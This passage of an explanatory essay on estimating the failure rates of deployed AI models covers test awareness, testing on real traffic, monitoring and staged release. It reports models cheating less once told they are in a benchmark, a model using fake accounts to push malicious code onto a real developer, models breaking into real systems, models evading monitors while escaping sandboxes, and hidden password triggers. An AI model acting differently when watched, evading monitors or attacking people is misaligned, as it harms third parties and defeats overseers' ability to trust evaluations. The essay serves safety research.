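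Partial recognition therefore loosens the tester's bound by a constant factor, which she can offset with more queries. After 3,000 queries without a failure, her bound would be 0.5% or 2.5% instead of 0.1%. This assumes that the test prompts that pass as real are otherwise typical of real ones, and that she knows the recognition rate for her own test. If the model recognises every test, ε is 0 and no number of queries can bound the deployed failure rate.

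Running more prompts also doesn't help if the model's behaviour throughout testing depends on a single judgement that it is being tested. Kaur points out that the results then can't be counted as independent evidence, because they all depend on that judgement. Test awareness can also make a red team's positive controls misleading. If it makes the real target's faults harder to find than the controls' faults, a campaign that finds no faults in the target is weaker evidence than it appears.

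### Acting differently because of a test

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, researchers can alter that suspicion and keep the task the same. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research describes such experiments in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, so in that case the test made the model look safer than it was.

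A small experiment on a newer model gives similar evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, gave two Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt opened with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | With the line |
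|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five but hardly affected its predecessor's. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of the planted traps in peralice's own benchmark, but it cheated on a standard programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws. Good results on the traps would therefore have been a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests.

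*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's review of transcripts from behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed the transcripts, and a judge scored them. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card barely estimates whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without those estimates, a reader can't correct the test results for awareness.

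Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

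Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their case supports this because the model wrongly believed it was in a simulation and could make the same mistake in deployment.

Better test results on newer models are hard to interpret because either improved training or awareness of being tested could produce them. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the better behaviour of models after Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

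### Testing on real traffic

The most direct reply is to give the new model a random sample of real prompts, such as last month's, and judge its answers. This removes the gap Kaur measured between benchmarks and ordinary queries. The sample also includes whatever attackers were sending at the time, and exact copies of real prompts contain no sign of a test.

The resulting certificate applies to last month's prompts. To extend it to next month's, the developer needs a limit on how much the traffic will change. Srivastava uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. If this distance is at most s, the average failure rates under the two distributions differ by at most s. After 3,000 clean queries, the bound for next month is therefore

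0.1% + s.

If s is 1%, the bound is 1.1%, and even unlimited queries can't bring it below 1%. A bound of one in a million would require s to be less than one in a million. Nobody can check that from samples, because most long prompts occur only once, so two samples from the same distribution may have no prompts in common.

Releasing a more capable model changes the traffic, because people bring it new tasks and attackers look for its particular weaknesses. Recorded conversations also fit the new model badly after the first turn, since the user was replying to the old model's answers. For an agent, the developer must also imitate websites, files and other tools. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal the test to the model, a problem that real prompts had solved.

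### Monitoring after release

Monitoring uses real prompts and real consequences, so the model has no separate test to recognise. Monitoring can also cover far more queries than any test. If a service handles n queries in a day and a perfect monitor sees no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three on the expected number of failures in the next day's n queries, provided the traffic stays the same. If the monitor catches only half the failures, the bound is six.

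The weak point is again the monitor's sensitivity, which the developer can measure only on failures she already knows about. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a search of its logs, mainly from tests and training. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

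The second search found all four known incidents, but this is only a small check on its sensitivity. A search with 47% sensitivity would still find all four about 5% of the time. Even if the four are typical, this result alone can't rule out that the search misses half of all such incidents.

The incidents also show how a test can differ from deployment in the other direction. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that accompany released models, as is standard in such tests. Discovering the incidents still changed Anthropic's view of its released models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty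 after the incidents.

Monitors may also become less sensitive as models improve. Developers commonly use one language model to review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI reports that when testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often evaded a monitor given only their actions.

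A monitor that only reads logs finds a failure after it has reached a user. The developer can apologise for an insulting reply and repair the model, but if the model has given someone instructions that help them make a weapon, the bound comes too late to prevent the harm. A monitor that can block an answer before the user sees it prevents some of this harm, but it then becomes part of the system whose worst-case failure rate has to be estimated.

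### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the damage by releasing the model to a small group first and treating each stage as a test for the next. If the first stage handles n queries without a failure and the second will handle 10n, the expected number of failures in the second is at most 30, with 95% confidence. If traffic only doubles at each stage, the limit is six, but the developer needs ten doublings to go from a million queries a day to a billion.

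These figures hold only if the users at each stage are alike, as they would be if the developer picked them at random. Developers often choose users they trust instead. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. This keeps dangerous abilities away from most attackers, but a clean record among vetted organisations is weak evidence about the public, because vetting is meant to exclude the people most likely to look for failures.

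Random selection doesn't solve the problem of a deliberate trigger either. Someone who knows the password can wait through every stage without using it. Until they use it, π is 0 in the real traffic, and the monitor's record of no failures is accurate. Once they do, π can rise to the share of traffic they control.
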